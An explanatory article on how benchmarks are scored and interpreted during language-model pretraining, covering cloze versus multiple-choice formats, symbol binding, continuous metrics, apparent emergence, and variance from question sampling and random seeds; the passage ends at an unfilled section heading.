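# Do benchmarks give usable signal on language models early in training, and how is that signal scored?

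## What are benchmarks used for while a language model is still being trained?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a language model can do. Researchers designed the best-known benchmarks to describe finished models. Developers now also run them during training and use the scores to choose between ways of training, as Madaan, Singh and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). A half-trained model gets many of the questions wrong, and the developer may be looking for a difference of only a point or two, so a benchmark that works well on finished models can be close to useless at this stage.

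A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. This is enough for almost any task that can be written as text to be continued, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model processes raw text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Developers measure the length of a training run in tokens and periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which they can test as if it were finished. Each run also has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting parameter values or the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds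 produce slightly different models, with slightly different scores.

Developers also watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. According to *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the small SmolLM models, the loss is enough to evaluate many choices of architecture. But it can mislead when developers choose training data. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Developers also can't compare the losses of models that split text into different tokens, so they use benchmarks in both cases.

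### How a score comes out of probabilities

Many of the benchmarks that developers use at this stage are multiple-choice tests. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 academic subjects. The model does not have to write an answer. A program gives it the question and looks up how probable the model finds each option as the next piece of text. If an option has several tokens, the program adds up their log-probabilities, each one conditional on the question x and on the tokens before it:

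ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?" and suppose that an early checkpoint gives "carbon" a probability of 0.10, and then gives "dioxide" 0.80 once "carbon" is in place. The whole answer has a probability of 0.08. With invented numbers for the other options, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Probability | Log-probability | Characters | Log-probability per character |
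|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.08 | −2.53 | 14 | −0.18 |
| oxygen | 0.12 | −2.12 | 6 | −0.35 |
| nitrogen | 0.03 | −3.51 | 8 | −0.44 |
| helium | 0.005 | −5.30 | 6 | −0.88 |

The model picks oxygen and scores 0 on raw log-probabilities, but dividing them by length makes it pick carbon dioxide and score 1. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that evaluators apply this correction because each additional token lowers the sum, so raw scoring often favours the shortest option. Evaluators have not settled on one correction. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, compares four variants, from no correction to one that discounts options the model would find likely even without the question.

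A benchmark's accuracy is the average of these zeros and ones over all its questions. With four options, guessing earns 25%, the chance level.

Suppose that some billions of tokens later the probability of "carbon" has risen to 0.14 and nothing else has changed. The probability of the correct answer is now 0.112, still behind oxygen, so raw accuracy on this question is still 0 although the model has learned something. Continuous metrics, which are computed from the probabilities themselves, do improve. The correct answer's share of the probability on the four options rises from 34% to 42%. Bits per byte (the negative log-probability of the correct answer in bits, divided by its length in bytes; lower is better) falls from 0.26 to 0.23. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, give this as the reason continuous metrics can reveal progress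 early in pretraining that accuracy misses.

The example uses the cloze format, in which the prompt shows only the question and the program scores each answer text as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters. Answer length no longer affects the scores, but the model must have learned to connect a letter with the text beside it.

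### What developers decide on early scores

Before a large run starts, its developers must choose the mixture of training text, the architecture (the model's internal layout) and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They settle many of these choices by ablation, which means training models that differ in one respect and comparing their benchmark scores. They run these tests because intuition is unreliable. For example, Hugging Face reports that training on papers from the arXiv repository does not produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, even though scientific papers look like ideal training text.

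Penedo and colleagues used the average benchmark score of models with 1.7 billion parameters to decide how to remove near-duplicate pages from FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of web text. They expected that removing duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots of the web would help. The procedure removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots, but models trained on what was left scored little better than models trained with the duplicates still in. So they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the pages that the procedure had kept and another on the pages it had discarded, after removing duplicates within the discarded pages. The model trained on the discarded pages scored better. They then switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

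Benchmarks are also used to choose a model's architecture. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tested how many attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier text, could share one store of information to save memory. Models with groups of up to eight heads sharing a store scored about as well as a model with a separate store for each head, while models with groups of sixteen or more scored clearly worse. This pattern was clear on HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense), MMLU and ARC (school science), but results on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, from the same suite, were noisier.

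Such comparisons are too expensive to make on finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100 processors. Later stages, which teach the model to reason and follow instructions, brought the total to 56 days, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) used around 6 million processor-hours. A team comparing two data mixtures at that size would have to pay for two such runs, or four if it repeated the comparison with a second seed.

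Small training runs use far less compute than large ones. In *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 testbed for training data by Li, Fang and colleagues, the smallest standard run takes 26 H100-hours and the largest takes 7,300, about 280 times as many. Developers save compute in two ways. They can train a model of the intended size for a shorter time, as Hugging Face did when it tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on 100 billion tokens before the full run of 11 trillion. Or they can train a proxy model, a small model that stands in for the large one. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token, and its developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters and half a billion active. The Olmo 3 recipe likewise came from work on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

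Even small runs add up to a lot of compute. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which together with debugging used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) attributes 82.2% of all processor-hours for one series of models to development work, and 68.5% for pretraining alone. If a benchmark can't distinguish between the candidates, much of that compute is wasted.

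Repeating runs with new seeds guards against chance results, but it is the first thing teams cut. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two cleaned versions of web text with five seeds each, but only at its smallest model size, because pretraining is expensive. At that size, the better corpus averaged 0.154 on a composite benchmark score and the other averaged 0.142. The better corpus's worst run (0.148) still beat the other's best (0.145). The comparisons at larger sizes rest on single runs.

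### Three uses of one score

A developer can use an early score to judge whether the model is improving, whether model A is better than model B, or how good the model will eventually become. These uses are easy to confuse, but a benchmark can be useful for one and not another.

A benchmark can track improvement only if scores rise as training goes on. For small models, scores on MMLU in the multiple-choice format hardly rise. *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists 25.9% for its one-billion-parameter model after 400 billion tokens and 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B, a different model of about the same size, after 4 trillion. Both scores are within two points of the 25% expected from guessing, despite the tenfold difference in training.

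HellaSwag, in which a model must identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, gives a usable curve in the first 200 billion tokens, but it is a weaker guide for choosing between models. In *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, the proposal for a contest in designing early benchmarks, Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) compared two models of equal size. One was trained only on web pages and the other on a mixture of educational pages, code and other knowledge-rich text. The two models scored about the same on HellaSwag, but the second was clearly ahead on MMLU questions in the cloze format. The HellaSwag result may have been accurate, since the two models could well be equal in everyday common sense, but it would not have helped a developer find out which mixture taught more science. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern across 25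 training corpora. HellaSwag scores changed very little from one checkpoint to the next, but the scores of different models were also close together.

A small error in forecasting benchmark scores does not show that a method will pick the better model. Suppose that two large models will reach 70% and 68%. A forecast of 60% and 58% is ten points off for each model but ranks them correctly, while a forecast of 68.5% and 69.5% is only 1.5 points off for each but ranks them wrongly. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested such decisions directly in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes with three seeds, though they stopped most of the repeat runs early. Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million parameters gave the right order at one billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. None of the eight forecasting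 methods they tried led to better decisions for the same amount of compute.

### How people began to grade the benchmarks

Developers who use benchmarks to guide training also need to check the benchmarks themselves. Qian and colleagues trace this practice to two data projects from June 2024, both of which did the checking informally. For DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues picked 22 of their 53 tasks for a core score because those tasks gave a low-variance signal even at small scale. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept eight benchmarks on which scores varied little between runs on different samples of the same data, rose more or less steadily during training, and were above chance. They set no numerical thresholds. In the same month, Madaan and colleagues published measurements from ten 7-billion-parameter training runs that differed only in their random seed, with 21 checkpoints from each.

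FineTasks turned the informal criteria into numbers later in 2024. Hugging Face wanted a version of FineWeb for many languages and did not know which non-English tests to trust. Its *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how the team trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters and ran them through 185 tasks in nine languages, using 73,000 processor-hours. The team graded each task on four properties: whether scores rise with training, how large they are relative to the variation between seeds, how far they get above chance, and whether models keep the same order from one checkpoint to the next. Numbers like these, which grade a benchmark by the scores many models and checkpoints get on it, are meta-measures. About half the tasks met the criteria. The team wanted a ranking at 30 billion tokens that would still hold at 300 billion. It conceded that it could not prove this, and checked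 for stable rankings within the short runs as a necessary condition.

Other projects soon adopted the criteria. *GneissWeb* (2025) used FineWeb's version to choose 11 tasks for its own data experiments, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues applied the FineTasks approach in *FineWeb2* (2025). *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a Portuguese model, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi one, screened their benchmarks in much the same way. The Hindi team dropped four well-known kinds of test, including TruthfulQA and COPA. The signal-to-noise thresholds can't be compared directly across projects, though. FineTasks sought a ratio above 20 and the Portuguese team called anything above 4 reasonable, but FineTasks divides by the variation between seeds, while the Portuguese team divides by the variation between checkpoints of one run.

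Meanwhile, researchers began to study early evaluation as a subject of its own. DataDecide, the E2LM competition, *Signal and Noise* and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* all date from 2025. The last of these re-evaluated between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. By the end of that year, Ettinger and colleagues had built a benchmark suite for Olmo 3 so that small runs could guide decisions. In November 2026, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* re-examined the DataDecide results under a stricter criterion, testing whether a small model's agreement with the large ones guarantees that the chosen corpus lowers accuracy by at most one point. The share of correctly ordered pairs alone never guaranteed this.

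Qian and colleagues studied how to run benchmarks rather than which ones to use. They scored six Norwegian models, trained on different corpora, on the same tasks under two setups. The setups differed in five settings, including the prompt format, length correction, metric and method of averaging. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. With six models and no ties, that means 12 of the 15 pairs swapped places. The corpus that came first under one setup came last under the other. Because so many settings changed at once, this is probably close to a worst case.

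## Why do scores sit at chance early in training?

A model that scores near chance (25%) on a four-option benchmark may still have learned something. It may know the answers but be unable to give them in the test's format, or its probabilities may be moving towards the correct answers without yet changing which option ranks first. It may also simply lack the knowledge. A developer can usually tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time.

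| Cause | What to change | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The format is beyond the model | Ask the same questions in the cloze format, or ask lettered questions whose answers stand in the prompt | The cloze score is above chance, or the model picks the wrong letter even with the answer in front of it |
| Accuracy hides gains | Score the same probabilities with a continuous metric | Correct answers gain on wrong ones from checkpoint to checkpoint while accuracy stays flat |
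| The knowledge is absent | Train further on relevant material and repeat the test | Neither of the other changes helps, but the extra training does |

### The step from an answer to its letter

The photosynthesis question looks like this in the two formats:

| | Cloze format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? Answer: | Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? A. oxygen B. carbon dioxide C. nitrogen D. helium Answer: |
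| Continuations the program compares | "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "nitrogen", "helium" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |

The cloze version is close to what the model does in pretraining. Many web pages mention carbon dioxide soon after photosynthesis, and a model that has learned this pattern will tend to get the question right. In the multiple-choice version, the model also has to give the letter next to "carbon dioxide". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this ability symbol binding.

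Researchers measured symbol binding, the ability to match each option's letter to its text, by shuffling the options. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model with perfect symbol binding picks the same answer text in all of them. A model that always answers "A" picks each text in a quarter of the orders, so the lowest score is about 25%. GPT-2 scored close to that. GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, did better but was still unreliable. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it chose A, which was pizza. When the researchers reversed the order, it chose A again, which was now French beans.

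Weak symbol binding made GPT-3 much less accurate in the multiple-choice format. On OpenBookQA, a set of school-science questions, it scored 41.4% in that format and 57.4% with the best version of the cloze format. Codex, which is GPT-3 after further training on computer code, did better in multiple choice, scoring 83.0% compared with 65.6% in cloze. Robinson and colleagues suspected that training on code improves symbol binding because programs constantly refer to values by a name or a position in a list. That can't be the whole explanation, since a version of GPT-2 with extra training on code did not get noticeably better at symbol binding.

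*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) reports an extreme case among hundreds of very small models trained on 1 to 6 billion tokens. All 435 models tested on 2,000 MMLU questions scored within five questions of 24.2%. Their scores were almost the same because the most probable letter never changed, so the benchmark measured only how often that letter was correct. The probabilities of the letters did differ between models on every question. This problem is easy to check for. If a checkpoint gives the same letter nearly every time, its accuracy does not measure what it knows.

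*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) also tested symbol binding without the need for knowledge, using a task in which the model only had to find the letter beside a given random token. Of three Chinchilla models, with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, only the largest beat chance. The 7-billion-parameter model beat chance on MMLU, but only when the researchers scored the text of the answers.

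*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) follows the same skill through training. Each prompt in its Colors task states a fact, such as that corn is yellow, and then asks for the colour of corn with four lettered options. Without the letters, every finished model tested answered every question correctly. When the letters were included, Olmo 7B's accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of training. Some of the checkpoints that passed still did badly on harder benchmarks, so their poor scores there must have had another cause. In the finished models, a small number of attention heads were mainly responsible for choosing the letter.

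### When multiple choice overtakes cloze

Madaan and colleagues showed in 2024 how much the format can matter in a real training run by testing their ten 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU in both formats. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on multiple choice and 37.5% on cloze. Monotonicity, the rank correlation between a run's successive scores and a steadily rising sequence, was 0.09 for multiple choice and 0.95 for cloze. A value of 1 means that every checkpoint scored higher than the one before.

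Their data also rule out the accuracy metric as the main cause. When they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct letter, the monotonicity of multiple-choice MMLU rose only to 0.15, so even a continuous metric revealed very little progress that accuracy had missed.

They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its multiple-choice score jumped and stayed above its cloze score. Finished models also score higher in multiple choice. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.7% in multiple choice and 60.6% in cloze. Across 70 models the two scores had a correlation of 0.92, which Madaan and colleagues took as a sign that early cloze results give some indication of later multiple-choice results. But the models ranged from half a billion to 236 billion parameters, and a high correlation over such a range doesn't mean that cloze scores can tell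 two similar models apart.

Cloze scores fall behind multiple-choice scores because the prompt doesn't list the options. The model can't compare them, and an option like "none of the above" makes no sense as a continuation. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, *OLMES* reports 93.7% for Llama 3 70B in multiple choice and 69.0% in cloze. The eight weakest of its 15 models scored near chance in multiple choice but above chance in cloze.

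The crossover comes at different token counts for different models. *OLMES* reports that OLMo-7B-0424 began to gain on multiple-choice MMLU after about 400 billion tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that the rise began at around 1 trillion tokens for OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token.

More recently, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 230 simple facts, such as capital cities and the instruments that musicians play. They counted a question format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. The model reached this threshold at step 70,000 for sentence completion, 85,000 for open questions and 99,000 for multiple choice. A checkpoint list in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) implies about 4.2 million tokens per step, which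 puts the three points at roughly 290, 360 and 415 billion tokens. These figures are approximate because the checkpoints were about 60 billion tokens apart. For questions that asked for the *incorrect* option, the model didn't reach the threshold until about 3.6 trillion tokens.

Very small models may never score above chance on MMLU. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) lists scores for the SmolLM2 family. The 360-million-parameter model scored 25% on MMLU, which is chance level, after about 4 trillion tokens of training, although it reached 70% on ARC-Easy, the simpler part of ARC. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored around 50% on MMLU after 11 trillion tokens.

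But model size alone doesn't determine whether scores rise above chance either. *IronLLM* (2026) reports 55.7% on MMLU for a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, while the larger OLMo 2 1B was still near chance after 4 trillion. The two models differ in both training data and training length, and nobody has separated these effects.

So a modern model with fewer than a billion parameters can learn a format that the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla failed to learn. This does not help much with early decisions, because an ablation of 100 billion tokens would end before every crossover listed here. IronLLM's developers still rely on cloze scores at that stage. In two of their runs, the cloze curves on MMLU and two Chinese benchmarks were smooth and easy to tell apart, while the multiple-choice curves stayed near 25% and kept crossing. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, by the organisers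 of the E2LM competition, also reports that cloze questions show a learning curve on MMLU where multiple choice does not. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, instead train checkpoints on the multiple-choice format before testing them.

Models can still have trouble with format after they have learned symbol binding. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 finished models without worked examples in the prompt. On MMLU the models averaged 63.6% in multiple choice and 40.1% in cloze, as one would expect. On HellaSwag they averaged 34.4% in multiple choice and 70.8% in cloze, because continuing a scene is more natural for a language model than picking the letter of a continuation. A capable model could therefore score not far above chance on HellaSwag in multiple choice.

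### How accuracy hides gains

Even in a suitable format, accuracy can miss progress. The photosynthesis question showed this for one small step, and the effect is larger over several checkpoints. Suppose four checkpoints assign the options the probabilities below. The last column gives the negative log-probability of the correct answer in bits, where lower is better.

| Checkpoint | Carbon dioxide (correct) | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Helium | Accuracy | Bits |
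|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.40 |

Between checkpoints 1 and 3, the probability of the correct answer, carbon dioxide, triples from 0.10 to 0.30, while accuracy stays at zero. The next increase is much smaller, but it makes carbon dioxide more probable than oxygen, so accuracy rises from zero to one.

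Accuracy on a full benchmark rises fairly smoothly if some questions are always close to switching from wrong to right, because a few then switch at each checkpoint. It stays flat for a long time if nearly all the questions are far from switching. The number of questions matters too. On COPA, which has only 100 questions, Madaan and colleagues measured a monotonicity of 0.56 with accuracy and 0.90 with a continuous metric. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042, it was 0.99 with both metrics.

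*From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a change during training that accuracy did not reveal. In its test, the prompt contains worked examples, and the correct answer is a combination that none of them shows. Early checkpoints tended to copy the ending of the most similar example. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the value that the question asked for began to influence the answer more than that example did. Accuracy was still below chance at the end of this period and passed it only at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

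A score clearly *below* chance is informative in itself, because something must be drawing the model towards a particular wrong answer.

A continuous metric such as the probability of the correct answer can rise just because the model has learned what answers usually look like. In that case the wrong options become more probable too, so the check has to compare correct answers with wrong ones. Different probabilities also don't imply different knowledge. The 435 small models disagreed on every MMLU question, but that doesn't by itself show that any of them knew more than the others.

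### Are sudden jumps real?

The threshold effect is central to a dispute about larger models, whose origins the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that models below a certain scale perform at random and models above it do far better. Their examples included multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that this could be a mirage created by the choice of metric. Accuracy and exact match (full marks for a perfect answer and none for anything else) jumped sharply, but the underlying probabilities improved smoothly and predictably with scale.

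A little arithmetic shows how exact match can produce a jump. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Probability per token | Probability of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

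A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.70 has learned a lot but still appears unable to do the task. When it improves from 0.80 to 0.95, it seems to gain the ability suddenly.

Some jumps remain under a continuous metric, so the choice of metric does not fully explain them. For example, the MMLU score of Madaan and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model jumped in both the continuous metric and accuracy.

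Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the random seed is part of the explanation. On some tasks, models of the same size mostly either succeed or fail, with few in between, and larger models are more likely to succeed. If 20% of seeds succeed at one size and 60% at the next, someone who trains a single model at each size may well see a failure followed by a success and call it a breakthrough, though the odds changed gradually. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern with continuous loss metrics, so scoring thresholds can't account for it.

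Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the public Pythia models, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different time for each seed. This jump never occurred in some of the smallest models, but it occurred in all ten seeds at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

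At the moment of the jump, several attention heads had learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, which recovered most of the missing performance. Their models were small, and their main tests used one prompt per task. A benchmark averages over many prompts, so its curve could be smoother.

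On current evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a harsh metric can make steady progress look sudden, but some abilities do arrive suddenly. Symbol binding looks like one of them. The Colors score rose sharply within 20,000 steps, and the skill depends on a few attention heads, which fits the account of Baherwani and colleagues, although they did not test it. If their account is right, two runs with identical recipes could score very differently on multiple-choice MMLU for a while because one learned to use the answer letters first.

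### When the knowledge is missing

On some benchmarks neither remedy helps, because the model can't yet do the task. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final number. There are no answer letters to match to options, and guessing earns almost nothing. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues scored 4.1% on GSM8K and 1.5% on MATH, a harder set. Switching to a continuous metric on GSM8K lowered monotonicity from 0.74 with accuracy to 0.30 with the log-probability of the correct answer.

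Developers can make a generative task easier by converting it to multiple choice. Ettinger and colleagues did this for their Olmo 3 suite with five tasks that call for short written answers. The conversion works when recognising an answer is a fair substitute for producing it, but a model that picks the right total from four numbers has not shown that it can do the calculation.

The alternative is to wait until the model has learned enough. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, state that mathematics and coding abilities usually emerge only after extensive training. They compared general web datasets by training new 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. To compare mathematics datasets, they instead started from a SmolLM2 checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. For each dataset, they trained this checkpoint on 60 billion tokens of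 that dataset mixed with 40 billion of the earlier text, while lowering the learning rate to zero.

With this method the differences became visible. The model peaked at 10% on GSM8K when trained on one existing dataset, OpenWebMath, and at 14% on another, InfiMM-WebMath. Ben Allal and colleagues attributed the low scores partly to a shortage of step-by-step reasoning in both datasets, so they built FineMath, which selects for it. With the best version of FineMath, the model scored twice as high on GSM8K as it had with InfiMM-WebMath, and six times as high on MATH. Only the training text changed, so the model must have been missing something that the new text supplied. Part of that may have been a tendency to write solutions in steps, which is not quite the same as mathematical knowledge.

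Size alone does not explain the early failures on GSM8K. The IronLLM model has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the models that scored 4.1%. It reaches 61.7% after training on 6.2 trillion tokens, with a growing share of mathematics, code and reasoning.

Missing factual knowledge is harder to confirm, because a model can retrieve a fact in one format and not in another. Elhelo and colleagues looked at cases where OLMo 3 7B could already retrieve a fact in one format and had learned to handle a second format for other facts. If the model drew on a single store of knowledge, it should have been able to retrieve the fact in the second format too, but it failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. The failure rate for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

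Transfer between formats was also uneven. Facts that the 7-billion-parameter model could retrieve by completing a sentence appeared on time in the other formats in 62% to 94% of cases, depending on the format. For facts it could retrieve through multiple-choice questions, the range was only 3% to 42%, excluding true-or-false questions, where the rate was higher. This is another reason to start with cloze questions early in training. But a checkpoint that misses a fact in one format may still retrieve it in another, so a developer should try several formats before concluding that the model hasn't learned it.

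## How much do scores vary by accident?

Suppose two models trained on different data score 38% and 37% on the same benchmark, in a format both can handle. The gap may reflect the data, or it may come from one of four accidents: which questions are in the test, the starting weights set by the seed, the order of the training text, or when the developer saved the checkpoint. If the model writes its answers by random sampling, the score can also change from one run to the next. Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers instead gives a checkpoint practically the same score every time.

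### The choice of questions

As Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a benchmark's questions can count as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. The model has some true accuracy on the whole pool, and its score on the test is an estimate of it. For a score p on n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is:

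p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

MMLU has 14,042 questions. For a model that scores 25.86%, the standard error is √(0.2586 × 0.7414 / 14,042) = 0.0037, so the 95% confidence interval is ±0.72 percentage points. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For a model that scores 11.89%, the standard error is √(0.1189 × 0.8811 / 164) = 0.0253, so the interval is ±4.95 points, or roughly 7% to 17%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the width takes four times as many questions.

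The formula treats the questions as independent, which makes the interval too narrow when they come in groups. DROP is a reading test with many questions on each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions. When Miller corrected for this on real results, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Ten runs of one recipe

The interval can be calculated from one trained model, but measuring the effect of the seed requires training the same model more than once. Madaan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens and tested all 210 checkpoints on 13 benchmarks.

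For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each of the 21 points and averaged the results to get the seed deviation in the table. The interval is also an average, over all 210 checkpoints. HumanEval's is narrower than the ±4.95 above because the average includes earlier checkpoints, which scored lower, and the formula gives narrower intervals for scores close to zero. The last column divides the interval by 1.96 to recover the standard error.

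| Benchmark | Questions | Mean final score (%) | Seed deviation (points) | 95% interval (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.21 | ±0.93 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 14,042 | 25.86 | 0.57 | ±0.72 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.47 | 0.22 | ±0.79 | 0.40 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.80 | 2.15 | ±8.30 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.89 | 1.11 | ±3.98 | 2.03 |

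Madaan and colleagues point out that the seed deviation is generally well below the 95% interval. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction and the seed deviation is a single standard deviation. The seed deviation is still smaller than one standard error in nine of the 14 tests (the 13 benchmarks, with MMLU counted in both formats). It is clearly larger for multiple-choice MMLU, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and slightly larger for two trivia tests.

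The seed deviation also changed during training, which the averages don't show. At the last checkpoint, it was 0.12 points on both HellaSwag and cloze MMLU, just over half the average for the whole run. On HumanEval it was 1.75 points, well above the average, probably because early scores were too close to zero to vary much. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so small differences between these figures mean little.

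### Why seeds usually matter less than questions

A small example shows why the seed deviation tends to be the smaller number. Imagine a test of 100 questions, half easy and half hard. Nine runs in ten get each easy question right, and one run in ten gets each hard question right. The average score is 50%.

If only the seed changes, each question contributes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.09) = 3 points, provided the questions vary independently. Drawing a new set of 100 questions as well adds a standard deviation of 4 points, because the new test might have 55 easy questions, or 45. Together the two sources give √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which matches the standard error formula for a score of 50% on 100 questions. A seed experiment keeps the questions fixed, so it measures only the 3 points that come from the seed.

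Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a general formula for the variance between seeds. If run-to-run errors on different questions are independent, this variance is the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) over all n questions, divided by n², where eᵢ is the share of runs that get question i wrong. It cannot exceed the sampling variance, and it is much smaller when most questions are answered correctly in nearly every run or in almost none.

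Jordan tested the rule on image classifiers, which take so little compute to train that the test could include 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. For the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the rule predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the measured value was 0.149. Runs that did well on half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half, so a lucky seed had not produced a better model. After only 4 passes, the rule predicted 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56. Runs that did well on one half of the images now also tended to do well on the other, so some seeds had produced better classifiers.

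This is relevant to early checkpoints, though an image classifier that sees the same pictures 64 times is very different from a language model that sees most of its text once. The closest language-model data come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers 50 runs of the small Pythia models, ten at each size, with 154 checkpoints per run. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers agreed much less. On ARC-Easy and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Cohen's κ between two seeds settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Many of the differences cancel out, so models can reach nearly the same score while getting different questions right.

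Changes on individual questions don't cancel out when many questions change together. This may be why the seed deviation on multiple-choice MMLU is larger than the standard error. A model that can't yet connect letters with answers may favour one letter, and if one run leans towards B and another towards C, their scores on hundreds of questions change at once. Madaan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Variation between training runs can also exceed sampling error after pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between repeated fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test.

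### Starting weights and data order

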